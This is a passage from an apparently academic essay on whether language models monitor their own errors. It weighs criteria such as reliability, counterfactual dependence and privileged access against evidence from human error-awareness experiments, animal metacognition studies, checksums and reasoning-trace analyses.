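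They then looked for the parts of each model that produced the report. Restoring 32 "gate heads" to their values from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even though the injection was still there. Giving those heads values from a run with an injection made the model report positions when nothing had been injected. One or two "router heads" later in the network helped determine which position it chose. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel had argued that behaviour like this could be generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own internal state can be a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

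A model might never enter a state produced by injection in ordinary use. Lindsey acknowledges that models don't encounter injections in training, and strong ones made Opus 4.1 lose track of the question or produce garbled text. So neither success nor failure at detecting injections shows whether a model would detect the smaller disturbances that accompany its own mistakes. Within-problem comparisons avoid this difficulty because the model reached every state in them by itself.

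### Looking for a shared cause

If researchers can find what produces a behaviour and what produces a report about it, they can check whether the two overlap. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine. In separate conversations, they asked it to state how much weight each feature carried, which they had never trained it to do. The correlation between its stated weights and those implied by its choices rose from 0.25 early in training to 0.83 later, although the choices improved only moderately.

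Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. To look for grounding, they estimated how much each part of the trained additions to a model contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones.

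This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to share a source with the choices they describe. But the dependence requirement matters most for models whose reports are accurate for an unrelated reason, and neither group was selected to represent them. We don't yet know whether the measure would distinguish such models from grounded ones.

The method's results would also need a different interpretation for errors. A report about a preference should share a cause with the choice, because the preference causes both and is what the report describes. But if the same parts of a model produced a wrong product and the "wait" after it, the "wait" might depend on the faulty processing rather than on the wrong product. In that case, it would have occurred even if the product had come out right by luck.

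### When another cue would have produced the signal anyway

Suppose a model detects that its product, 112, is wrong and writes "wait" for that reason. Suppose it also writes "wait" on every twentieth line, whether or not there is an error, and this is the twentieth line. It would have written "wait" even if the product had been right, so the "wait" seems not to depend on the error that caused it.

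Barrington discusses a similar case from Nozick, in which a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would hide it and tell her he was well. She seems to know that he is well, although she would believe it either way. Nozick's solution is to hold her method fixed, because if the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would see it. Barrington replies that it is unclear what her method is, since it could be described as using her eyesight, looking at her grandson or watching him run. Reliabilists have this problem in choosing the relevant kind of process. He adds that a backup can use the same method. If the boy were ill, he might sit reading, and she would see him and assume he was well.

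Lewis instead looks for a chain of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an assassin who shoots a dictator while a second assassin stands ready to fire if she doesn't. The dictator's death doesn't depend on her decision to shoot, because he would have died anyway. But once her bullet is in flight and the second assassin has held his fire, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depended on her decision. In the same way, a "wait" could depend on an internal state that depended on the error. To show this, researchers would have to trace the links inside the model, as Zou and colleagues began to do for injected concepts.

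The habit is more troubling if it covers every line. *Censored Vision* discusses Lewis's example of someone whose eyes work normally, but who has a censor standing by to give him the same visual experience if the scene were any different. The scene causes his experience, but he could not use that experience to detect a change. Similarly, if a model wrote "wait" after every line, nobody could use the word to find its errors, even if errors caused some of the instances. If the habit acts as a backup only at every twentieth line, researchers can look at the other lines, where the model's sensitivity to its errors should still show.

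### Dependence without reliability, and reliability without dependence

A signal can depend entirely on errors and still miss most of them. Suppose a system checks only the last digit of each product it calculates. For 17 × 6, it multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42 and flags any answer that doesn't end in 2. It never flags a right answer, so every flag would have been absent if the answer had been right. But it misses wrong answers that end in 2, such as 112. If 85% of the system's errors left the last digit correct, the check would miss 85% of them.

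A signal can also catch most errors without depending on any of them. Suppose a system answers a mixture of primary-school sums and olympiad problems, and flags every olympiad problem. It might flag nearly all its errors this way, but it would have flagged the same problems even if it had solved them correctly. Someone deciding which answers to check could find this signal much more useful than the last-digit check, although only the last-digit check responds to mistakes.

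A weak signal can lie between these extremes. In the 1,000-answer example, the signal occurs on 15% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Suppose the errors themselves cause the whole difference, and an error never prevents a signal. Then about 20 of the 30 signals on wrong answers would have occurred even if the answers had been right, and only about 10 depended on the errors. Lewis requires the chance of an event to be "much less" without its cause, and it is doubtful that 10% is much less than 15%. If we keep the word "much", we need to decide how large the difference must be, as the reliabilist does. If we drop it, the system counts as monitoring itself because about 10 of its 110 signals depended on errors, and the rates alone can't identify which ones.

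## Simple rules that predict errors from difficulty

A rule that flags every hard problem can catch most of a system's errors without checking any of its answers. The four views disagree about whether following such a rule counts as self-monitoring. The rule is a good first test of these views because we know exactly how it works.

Suppose a system attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. The rule flags all the hard problems and none of the easy ones.

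| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 50 | 450 | None |
| Hard problems | 250 | 250 | All 500 |
| Both | 300 | 700 | 500 |

The rule flags 250 of the 300 wrong answers (a hit rate of 83%) and 250 of the 700 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 36%), which gives an AUROC of about 0.74. The signal that occurred on 15% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones had an AUROC of only 0.525. Half the answers the rule flags are wrong, so revising them raises accuracy whenever revision is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

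But the rule flags every answer to a hard problem, right or wrong, and no answers to easy ones. Its AUROC within each group is therefore exactly 0.5, which means it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the problems are equally hard.

Requiring more reliability doesn't exclude the rule. If the system got 1% of the easy problems wrong and 90% of the hard ones, the same rule would have a hit rate of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 9% and an AUROC of 0.95. A system that notices one in five of its mistakes and never raises a false alarm has an AUROC of 0.60, so a minimum AUROC high enough to exclude the difficulty rule would exclude this system first. Requiring domain generality doesn't exclude the rule either, as long as the system can tell hard problems from easy ones in every domain. Only the requirement that the signal depend on the error excludes the rule, as it excluded the flags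 on olympiad problems.

The rule has some merit. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument about climbers who double-check their equipment. To double-check only when they had made a mistake, they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to detect. If they can't be, the sensible policy is to check whenever the climb makes a mistake likely or dangerous, whether or not they have made one.

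A good difficulty rule may also require some self-knowledge, since a problem that is hard for one system may be easy for another. But knowing that you are usually late on Mondays is different from noticing that you are late today. The rule could issue all 500 flags before the system started work, so they can't depend on how the work went. If the system instead judged a problem to be hard because its own attempt was going badly, its flags would carry information about its processing, but it would no longer be judging difficulty from the problem alone.

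### Public and private mechanisms

Hampton would count the difficulty rule as metacognition. By his broad definition, a student who spends most of her study time on the longest chapters is monitoring and controlling her learning, even though anyone could see which chapters are longest. He calls a mechanism public if it relies on information that others could observe, and private if it relies on the subject's privileged access to its own cognitive states.

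In his first example, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You have to search your memory, and nobody else can do that for you. In his second, a friend asks whether you could answer a question about psychology from the friend's six-year-old. You can rely on your training and on what six-year-olds usually ask, and your friend could judge this about as accurately as you.

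An animal that declines the tests it would fail might be using any of four mechanisms, of which Hampton counts only the last as private:

- Environmental cues: it reacts to something about the test, such as a range of tones that has seldom earned it a reward.
- Behavioural cues: it reacts to its own behaviour, such as wavering between two paddles, which tends to accompany mistakes.
- Response competition: it can make only one response, so when neither answer attracts it strongly, it is more likely to decline.
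- Introspection: it reacts to a private state, such as uncertainty or a weak memory.

All four could explain why the dolphin declined tones close to 2,100 Hz. It could have learned which tones to avoid. It could also have learned to decline whenever it wavered, which it did on the difficult tones. Hampton warns against treating the wavering as a sign that the dolphin knew it was uncertain, because an animal that doesn't know how to respond will be slow whether or not it knows that it is uncertain. All three paddles were available at once, so a weak tendency to press the other two would have made the dolphin more likely to press the one for declining.

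Researchers can test for environmental cues by changing the stimuli, for instance by switching the dolphin to tones around 3,100 Hz. They can exclude behavioural cues by making the animal choose before it sees the test, before there is anything to make it hesitate. They can exclude response competition by offering the option to decline before or after the test instead of during it. Introspection has no test of its own, so Hampton infers it only when the other explanations fail. He assesses those explanations for four experiments as follows.

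| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rats judging the length of noises | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Monkeys betting on their answers | No | Possible | No |
| Monkeys accepting or declining memory tests | No | Unlikely | No |

Hampton ran the last of these himself in 2001. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test for a favourite reward or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive one. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They declined more often after longer delays, and they overwhelmingly declined when Hampton had shown no picture. They saw new pictures every day and chose before the test appeared. Hampton tentatively considers introspection the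 most likely explanation, but a monkey might, for example, have recognized from its posture or level of arousal that it had not been paying attention.

Hampton's distinction differs from the one between monitoring a problem and monitoring oneself, because a public mechanism can still be a way of monitoring oneself. An animal's wavering is public, since anyone watching can see it, but it is still a fact about how the animal's processing is going. The length of a chapter is also public, but it isn't a fact about the student.

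### Comparing the system with an outside observer

Hampton's remark about the friend suggests testing whether a system predicts its own errors better than an outside observer with the same public information. The difficulty rule fails this test because anyone who can sort the problems can apply it equally well.

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison. They asked people which words in a list had influenced their later answers, and asked outside observers to guess. The two groups largely agreed, but neither was right about the words' influence. Critics complained in August 2026 that experiments on introspection in language models often leave out the observer. If a model predicts its own behaviour correctly 70% of the time, we can't interpret that score without knowing whether a stranger reading its transcripts would have done as well.

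Some experiments do include an observer. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the researchers could measure directly which sentence each model favoured and how strongly. They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another model's.

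Two models with similar training will have similar probabilities, however, and a model always resembles itself most. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with very close relatives, including versions that differed only in their random starting values. The models' answers were usually correct, but they matched the models' own probabilities no better than those of their close relatives. The correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with strings of random words, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree. The researchers allow that larger or commercial models might do better. Their result also concerns preferences between sentences, and a model without access to those preferences could still detect a mistake in its arithmetic.

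Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and his fever caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

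They applied this to the experiment in which a model judged its own temperature setting from a sentence it had written. Models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own setting than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

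Lindsey's internality criterion is too strict as a requirement for monitoring errors, because it would exclude a model that caught a mistake by rereading its own trace. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) states a similar condition, which would exclude the same model. It requires that an observer who has only the model's input and output text be unable to recover the information reliably.

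The observer may also predict a system's errors better than the system does because it knows more. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether they or another model had answered exam questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did, which the researchers attribute to Qwen knowing more of the answers. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally accurate, at 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. The two accuracy figures alone therefore don't show that either model could predict Llama's mistakes.

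In the same paper, a single model trained on eight models' records of past performance predicted their correctness better than separate models trained on one record each, raising the AUROC by 0.041 on average. Much of what predicts one model's errors evidently predicts other models' errors too.

This overlap can hide a system's advantage over an observer. Suppose the system in the example flags every hard problem, but gives an especially strong signal on 50 of its 250 wrong answers to them and on none of its right answers. Among the hard problems, its AUROC is 0.60, while an observer who knows only that the problems are hard stays at 0.50. Over all 1,000 problems, the system scores 0.77 and the observer 0.74, a gap that a small study could easily miss. The scores are close because the system, like the observer, predicts errors mostly from difficulty.

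Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, seem to have found such a case. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations as it processed the question, and others read a different model's. On full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the remaining questions, where only one model was right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

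The factual result suggests that a model has some information about its own memory that other models lack. The mathematical result is harder to interpret because the probes read the activations before the model began its answer. Any mistake in the calculation had yet to happen, so the experiment couldn't show whether anything inside the model registers a mistake after it occurs.

Kumaran and colleagues did look for signals about answers the model had already given. They found that its internal activations predicted which errors it could correct, while its visible behaviour did not. The activation pattern that indicated an error was also almost completely independent, geometrically, of the one that indicated whether the model knew the answer. They conclude that the error signal isn't a stand-in for difficulty. This is encouraging, but geometrically independent patterns can still tend to occur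 together. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would be more convincing.

When models have to say in words how well they will do, an observer can often predict their success better than they can. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks without solving them. The paper reports that they recognized the hardest tasks, but that among the rest their ratings were barely related to their success. A difficulty rule based on such ratings would do worse than the one in the example.

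A record of past results can help a system predict its own accuracy, but an observer can use the same record. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models that interpret images to predict their accuracy. Without a record, their predictions were off by 22 percentage points on average. After they saw 15 of their own marked answers for each type of question, the error fell to 12.3 points. Using the share of right answers in the record as the prediction would have reduced the error to 8.7 points, and adjusting that share towards other models' average accuracy cut it to 5.8. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise attributes the improvement in models' predictions of their own behaviour to the information in the record rather than to privileged self-knowledge. These tasks concern overall rates, however, and a system that estimates its error rate poorly could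 still be good at noticing individual errors.

A signal that predicts a system's errors better than an observer can is good evidence that the system is using more than public information about difficulty. Failure to outpredict the observer is weaker evidence against monitoring, especially when the observer can read the system's answer and find the same mistake in it.

### Response times, spelling and checksums

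A rule that flags slow answers comes closer to self-monitoring than the difficulty rule does. Suppose the system attempts one hard problem 100 times and gets it wrong 50 times, and that 35 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones take longer than a minute. The rule's AUROC on this problem is 0.70, while the difficulty rule's would be 0.5. The rule is at least a crude form of self-monitoring because it uses a fact about how the system's processing went. However, slowness isn't an error, and the rule would still flag a slow answer that turned out right by luck.

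Animals may use such a rule. The monkeys that bet on their answers tended to be slower when they were wrong and when they bet low. Hampton suggests looking for cases where slowness and error don't occur together. In another experiment, a monkey named Baker often declined to say whether a shape was new, although he was usually right about new shapes when he answered. If he was also slow to answer on those trials, he was probably relying on his response time rather than on how well he remembered.

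A spell-checker responds to the error itself. It flags "teh" but not "the". It misses "form" where the writer meant "from" and wrongly flags unusual surnames, but length and difficulty don't affect it. But it doesn't clearly count as monitoring itself, because it detects the writer's mistakes rather than its own and would work just as well on anybody's essay. If a writing system ran a spell-checker on each draft and corrected what it found, however, the system as a whole would be catching its own errors. The spell-checker would still work on anybody's writing, but so would the knowledge of spelling that a person uses to proofread her own letter.

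A checksum avoids this complication, because the same computer can make the error and detect it. A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from some data and stores with it. A very simple one adds the digits of a number and keeps the last digit of the sum. The digits of 4719 add up to 21, so the computer stores 47191. If it later copies this as 42191, the first four digits add up to 16. That sum ends in 6 instead of 1, so the computer flags the copy and makes another.

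This check catches every copy with exactly one wrong digit and never flags a correct copy. The flag depends on the error, since there would have been no flag if the computer had copied the 7 correctly. The check misses some other faults, such as two swapped digits, but for single wrong digits it meets every requirement except, perhaps, domain generality.

Even that is debatable. Checksums work equally well on bank records, photographs and novels, without being adjusted for the content. But they detect only faults that arise after the computer has calculated the code. If a clerk types 4719 when the customer's number is 4179, the computer calculates the checksum from the wrong number, so it won't detect the mistake. Checksums are therefore general if domains are kinds of content, but narrow if domains are kinds of fault. Someone who wants to exclude checksums for being narrow must define domains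 by kind of fault, and must then explain why a person who could notice only her slips in arithmetic would not be monitoring her arithmetic.

Agolli's paper suggests a different condition. It distinguishes information that a system contains, information that the system uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and information that it can draw on when judging whether those conclusions are justified. A computer that stores a checksum but never compares it with the data only contains the information. A computer that compares them and makes a new copy also uses the information, but it makes no further judgment about whether its copy is justified, so requiring the third kind of information would exclude it.

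However, this requirement would also exclude systems that seem to monitor themselves well. Agolli argues that an AI agent could reliably keep its sound conclusions and drop its unsound ones by using information that its self-assessment can't access, and he regards this as a real competence. If such an agent dropped a conclusion because it was wrong, it would be strange to deny that some part of the agent had detected the error just because its self-assessment had not.

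A computer that uses a checksum registers its copying errors, because a state inside it depends on whether the copy is wrong, and that state causes it to make a new copy. Those who treat the checksum as a counterexample to the dependence view can object that any definition that includes it has missed the point, since psychologists who spent decades testing dolphins and monkeys were looking for more than a cheap computer can do. This is a reasonable complaint about what makes self-monitoring interesting, but it doesn't show that the computer fails to register its errors. Hampton expects most researchers to care more about private mechanisms, and they can specify those explicitly.

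Accepting the checksum as minimal monitoring therefore seems better than adding a condition just to exclude it. This means that many ordinary machines monitor themselves in some narrow respect, and that calling a system self-monitoring doesn't imply that it understands anything or is conscious. A method's usefulness is also a poor guide to whether it counts as monitoring. The difficulty rule catches 83% of the system's errors without monitoring any of them, whereas even a checksum that caught only one faulty copy in ten would be monitoring the copying.

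## How people fare under each requirement

People are the standard example of a system that monitors itself, so a requirement that people fail is probably too strict, at least for the most basic kind of monitoring. But people catch most of their errors in some tasks and fewer than half in others, so whether they fail a requirement also depends on the task.

### Wrong responses in fast choices

The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt (1966) had people make a rapid series of choices, some with four possible responses and some with ten. Their errors were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. The responses that corrected the errors were faster by the same amount, which suggests that people didn't start the choice again. They had probably worked out the right response soon after making the wrong one. The first correct response after a correction was slower than usual.

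Ficarella, Rochet and Burle, in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, write that people consciously perceive most of the overt errors they make in experiments. Recordings from the muscles used to respond also revealed "partial errors", in which the muscles for the wrong response begin to act, but too weakly to complete it. People corrected these efficiently but were poor at noticing them. Their high rate of detection therefore applies only to errors that become overt responses.

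Detection can also get worse when people can't see what they should be responding to. In a flanker task, people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and try to ignore its neighbours. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* reports that, in a version with an invisible target, 21 people noticed more than 40% of their flanker errors and 12 noticed fewer. The researchers chose the 40% cutoff after seeing the results, but the detection rates seemed to form two clusters, so an average would describe neither group well.

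### Glances in the wrong direction

People usually know when they have pressed the wrong button, so researchers needed a different task to study unnoticed errors. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) briefly flashed a white circle on one side of a screen and asked 15 students to look at the opposite side as quickly as possible. Flashes attract the eyes automatically, so the students often looked towards the circle first. A second after the flash, they pressed the space bar if they thought they had done this. An eye tracker recorded where they had actually looked.

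Scaled to 1,000 trials, the results were as follows.

| | Reported an error | Reported no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked towards the flash | 74 | 112 | 186 |
| Looked away from the flash | 15 | 799 | 814 |
| All trials | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 40%, the false-alarm rate is about 2% and the precision is 83%. The AUROC is 0.69, compared with 0.525 in the 1,000-answer example, and the type 2 d′ is about 1.8, compared with 0.25.

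The students' reports were therefore usually correct, but the students failed to report most of their errors. The hit rate was about 22 times the false-alarm rate, and there were 4.4 correct movements for each error, so acting on a report would improve accuracy on average unless revision spoiled correct responses about five times as readily as it repaired wrong ones. The absence of a report is much less informative, lowering the chance that the student looked the wrong way only from 19% to 12%.

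These rates come from a somewhat selected group, because the researchers replaced three participants whose noticed or unnoticed errors made up less than 2.5% of trials. This would tend to remove people who noticed almost all or almost none of their errors. But other experiments had similar results. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite one in which people noticed half of their errors, and Taylor and Hutton's *Error awareness and antisaccade performance* also reports that people are typically unaware of a large proportion of their errors.

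### Using more information than the response did

A hit rate of 40% looks less poor given how much information the students had. If we treat the task as an evenly balanced choice between left and right, with no preference for either side, getting 81% of trials right corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. An ideal judge with only the information behind the first movement, and the same false-alarm rate as the students, would catch about 8% of the errors.

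The students caught 40%, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 3.8 and an M-ratio of about 2. A ratio above 1 is possible because people can use information that arrives after they respond. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe a common theory in which the brain stores a copy of the command it sent to the muscles and keeps processing what the person saw, then compares the response it made with the one the situation required.

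This calculation is rough, because it uses averages over 15 people and treats an automatic glance as a decision based on weak evidence. But it shows that people can miss most of their errors and still know far more about them than their original responses would imply. In unhurried judgements, people usually have M-ratios below 1, because less new information arrives after they answer and they lose some of what they had. People would therefore meet a minimum M-ratio more easily when they are rushed into mistakes than when they think carefully and are simply unsure.

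### Errors in statistics problems

People reasoning at length have more time to notice their mistakes, but they can also make more kinds of mistake. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors, or 45%. The 95% interval is about 32% to 58%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each person made several of the errors.

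About half of the detected errors were errors of computation. People most often found their errors by noticing that a calculation had given an extreme value. A student who calculates an average height of 17 metres, for example, knows that something is wrong without rechecking any steps. This signal depends on the error, since the correct calculation would have given an ordinary height. But like the check on the last digit of a product, it misses every error whose result looks normal, such as an average of 1.68 metres instead of 1.74.

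The researchers also told people to check each step after completing it. This eliminated nine errors, though many people checked in a routine or superficial way. People repeated a solution to see whether they got the same result, but only when they had these instructions.

Allwood studied students' errors in 1984. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, explains that the students sometimes searched for an error because they suspected something was wrong, and sometimes because they had a particular mistake in mind. In many other cases, they checked their work as a precaution, without sensing a problem. These routine checks often found errors that the students had not suspected.

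A student makes a routine check whether or not there is an error, but her conclusion may well depend on whether there is one. A careful student will seem to raise many false alarms if we count every recheck as an error signal, but she may raise almost none if we count only the moments when she decides that a step is wrong. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell from the 45% hit rate how selective people were.

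### Sensitivity without awareness

Some people want self-monitoring to indicate awareness of one's mistakes. Two kinds of experiment suggest that the permissive requirement can't guarantee this.

*Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013) showed that people doing a simple decision task could tell their correct judgements from their incorrect ones at better than chance, even when they had not consciously seen the stimulus. They could not have detected their errors by comparing their responses with what they saw.

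They may have relied on how easily the response came to them. People can report whether choosing an action felt easy even when they are unaware of the stimulus that made it easy or hard. If responses that come easily are more often right, this feeling would give people some sensitivity to their errors. In a related task with digits, brain recordings distinguished right from wrong responses only when people had consciously seen the digit. This fits the idea that the brain needs a conscious representation of the required response to detect an error explicitly, and that the remaining sensitivity to errors comes from weaker cues.

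In the eye-movement experiment, the students knew what they were supposed to do but often didn't notice when they had done something else. Scalp electrodes picked up a brain wave, the error negativity, that peaked about 80 milliseconds after a wrong movement began. It was about equally large whether or not the student reported the error. A later wave, between 200 and 400 milliseconds, was much larger for reported errors. On correct trials that followed a reported error, students took 349 milliseconds to move their eyes, compared with the usual 323. After unreported errors they took 321.

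The early wave seems to show that the brain registers errors the person is unaware of. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, explain that researchers saw the wave as a good candidate for testing this idea. But the psychologist Ardi Roelofs has cited a meta-analysis which found that the wave's size can depend on awareness. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* replies that the wave still occurs on trials without awareness, and that whatever produces a large wave may then cause awareness.

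Researchers average the wave over many trials, so it can't show how many of the 112 unreported errors the brain registered. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also allow that students were partly aware of some errors and decided not to report them. Even so, if the early wave registers errors without awareness, it satisfies the permissive requirement but seems to do little for the student. Theories that require a signal to be useful would need evidence that the wave serves some other purpose.

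Corrections are an even less certain sign of awareness. The students' eyes moved back in the right direction after about 97% of the wrong movements, including those the students didn't report. Counting these corrections as detected errors would give a hit rate of 97% instead of 40%. But the students may just have been carrying out the movement they had intended all along. On one theory, a person's attention goes straight to the correct side while the eyes go to the wrong one, so the person experiences only a correct movement. The second movement would then depend on the instruction to look there, and the error would determine only where it started. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* extends the question of unconscious correction to typing, where a repair more clearly involves undoing something.

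### Whether people respond to the error itself

The eye-movement experiment can also be used to check whether the students reported errors or only difficult trials. On half of the trials, the researchers briefly highlighted the correct side before the flash. This made errors more common, for reasons they couldn't explain. Students made 85% of their reported errors and 79% of their unreported ones on these trials. Of the roughly 500 highlighted trials in every 1,000, the students looked the wrong way on about 151 and reported 63 of these errors, a hit rate of 42%. They looked the right way on the other 349, and even if all 15 false alarms occurred there, the false-alarm rate would be only 4%.

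Difficulty, at least of this kind, therefore can't explain the students' reports, and neither can speed. Wrong movements began about 200 milliseconds after the flash, much sooner than most correct ones, so a student could have reported an error whenever she moved quickly. But in about one trial in ten, students made a correct movement that was nearly as fast. Even if every false alarm came from these trials, students would have reported an error on at most one in seven of them, whereas they reported 40% of actual errors. The errors they reported were also about as fast as the errors they missed.

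Slowness would be an even worse cue to error in this task, because the choices were fast and the slow movements were usually correct. It may be more useful for hard questions, where people often hesitate before a wrong answer.

The students tended to notice errors that were slightly larger and took longer to correct, though the noticed and unnoticed errors overlapped a lot. Perhaps they noticed that their eyes had stayed on the wrong side. This would still be a response to the error, because a correct movement wouldn't have put their eyes there.

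Other experiments show that some human signals depend on a mismatch that usually accompanies an error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe one in which Marten Scheffers and Michael Coles asked people to identify faint letters and rate whether their response was correct. The size of the early brain wave followed the ratings even when the ratings were wrong. It was large when people were sure they had made an error but were right, and small when they were sure they were right but had made an error.

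Suppose someone misreads an H as an S and tries to press the button for S, but her finger slips and she presses the one for H. Her response is correct, but she gets an error signal because it doesn't match what she thinks she saw. If she presses the button for S as planned, her response is wrong, but she gets no error signal because there is no mismatch. Her signal detects slips but not mistaken plans, like the language model's signal in the experiments with injected thoughts. If this limitation excluded the model's signal from self-monitoring, it would also exclude an important human one.

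### Two replies to human failure

Someone who requires reliability could reply that people need only the capacity to catch their errors, even if they don't always use it. Routine checks revealed errors that the statistics students could recognize but had missed, so they had more capacity than they used. This reply also explains why a student who misses one wrong glance can still notice the next.

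But being able to monitor is different from monitoring. A sleeping lifeguard knows how to watch a pool but isn't watching it, while one who is awake and looking at the water is watching it even if she misses a swimmer in trouble. So when a person doesn't notice an error, we need to know whether they were checking at the time and missed it, or weren't checking at all. The early brain wave is some evidence that the students were still comparing their movements with the instruction, whereas a general ability to find errors when asked would not be.

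The other reply is that people monitor themselves in some tasks and not in others. If so, a requirement that people fail on eye movements may give the correct result there. Panko's rough figures for spreadsheets show how much error detection can vary within one kind of work. People find 85 to 99% of typing and pointing slips, 40 to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as leaving out a cost. Some of these figures come from people inspecting spreadsheets with planted errors, so they don't measure self-monitoring alone. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) also cites Allwood's 1984 study and others as evidence that people are especially poor at finding omissions.

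This reply is convincing in extreme cases. Someone who never notices that she has left out a cost isn't monitoring for omissions under any of the four views. The reply also fits the finding that skill at judging oneself is only partly shared across domains, which counts against requiring a single ability that works everywhere.

The difficult cases are in the middle. If monitoring required a hit rate above 50%, the people who solved the statistics problems would probably not have been monitoring themselves, even when they stopped because a result looked wrong and then found the mistake. Finding a mistake this way is about as clear a case of self-monitoring as we could ask for. Panko reports that people overestimate their ability to detect errors. This shows that they are worse at monitoring themselves than they believe, but it doesn't show that they do it much less than they think, since the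 people in these experiments still caught a substantial share of their mistakes.

Requiring high precision instead would avoid this problem for eye movements, where 83% of the reports were correct. Lowering the minimum hit rate to 30% would include both the eye movements and the statistics problems, but the main reason for choosing that figure would be that people reach it.

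## Whether reasoning models' spontaneous revisions follow their errors

The eye-movement experiment gave us hit and false-alarm rates for people because a tracker recorded where each student had looked, regardless of what the student then reported. To get the same rates for a reasoning model, we need to know how often it revises a wrong step or answer and how often it revises a correct one. Most studies of reasoning traces instead report measures such as the share of rechecks that lead to a correction or the accuracy of the answers that follow a revision.

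The likely reason is that a program can mark a final answer instantly, but someone has to read a long trace to judge each step as it stood before the model reconsidered it. Researchers come closer when they ask a model to review a finished answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* defines a "HarmRate", the share of right first answers that become wrong, and a "RecoveryRate", the share of wrong ones that become right. But a model can also replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, which would count towards its hit rate but not its RecoveryRate. In *MatSciBench*, 28% of the answers that were wrong both before and after a review had changed.

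### Rechecks that find nothing

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight open reasoning models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every line in each trace that gave an answer, then compared each answer with the next. Over 90% of the time, the reasoning in between was "confirmatory", meaning that both answers were right or that the model had repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one less than 2% of the time.

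*Self-Verification Dilemma*, which found that 85 to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory, examines intermediate steps as well as final answers. GPT-5 classified the steps in traces from four open models on four sets of mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning, and the share was highest on the easiest set. If models rechecked their work because they had detected errors, we would expect more rechecking on hard problems, where models make more errors.

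A model that caught every mistake could produce figures very similar to these, because most of what it checks is right, so neither result shows that models hardly respond to their mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answer was right on 95.2% of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and its traces stated an answer 6.34 times on average. The traces therefore contained about 2,670 stretches of reasoning between answers, but only 24 wrong first answers. If the model had corrected all 24 at the first opportunity and made no further errors, less than 1% of those stretches would have been corrective. Similarly, if one rechecked step in ten is wrong, a perfect checker will find no error 90% of the time.

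Frequent rechecking on easy problems isn't evidence of insensitivity either, since the models may be making routine checks, as the statistics students did.

Kang and colleagues also report how many first and final answers were right, so we can calculate what share of the errors in the first answers were gone by the end of the trace.

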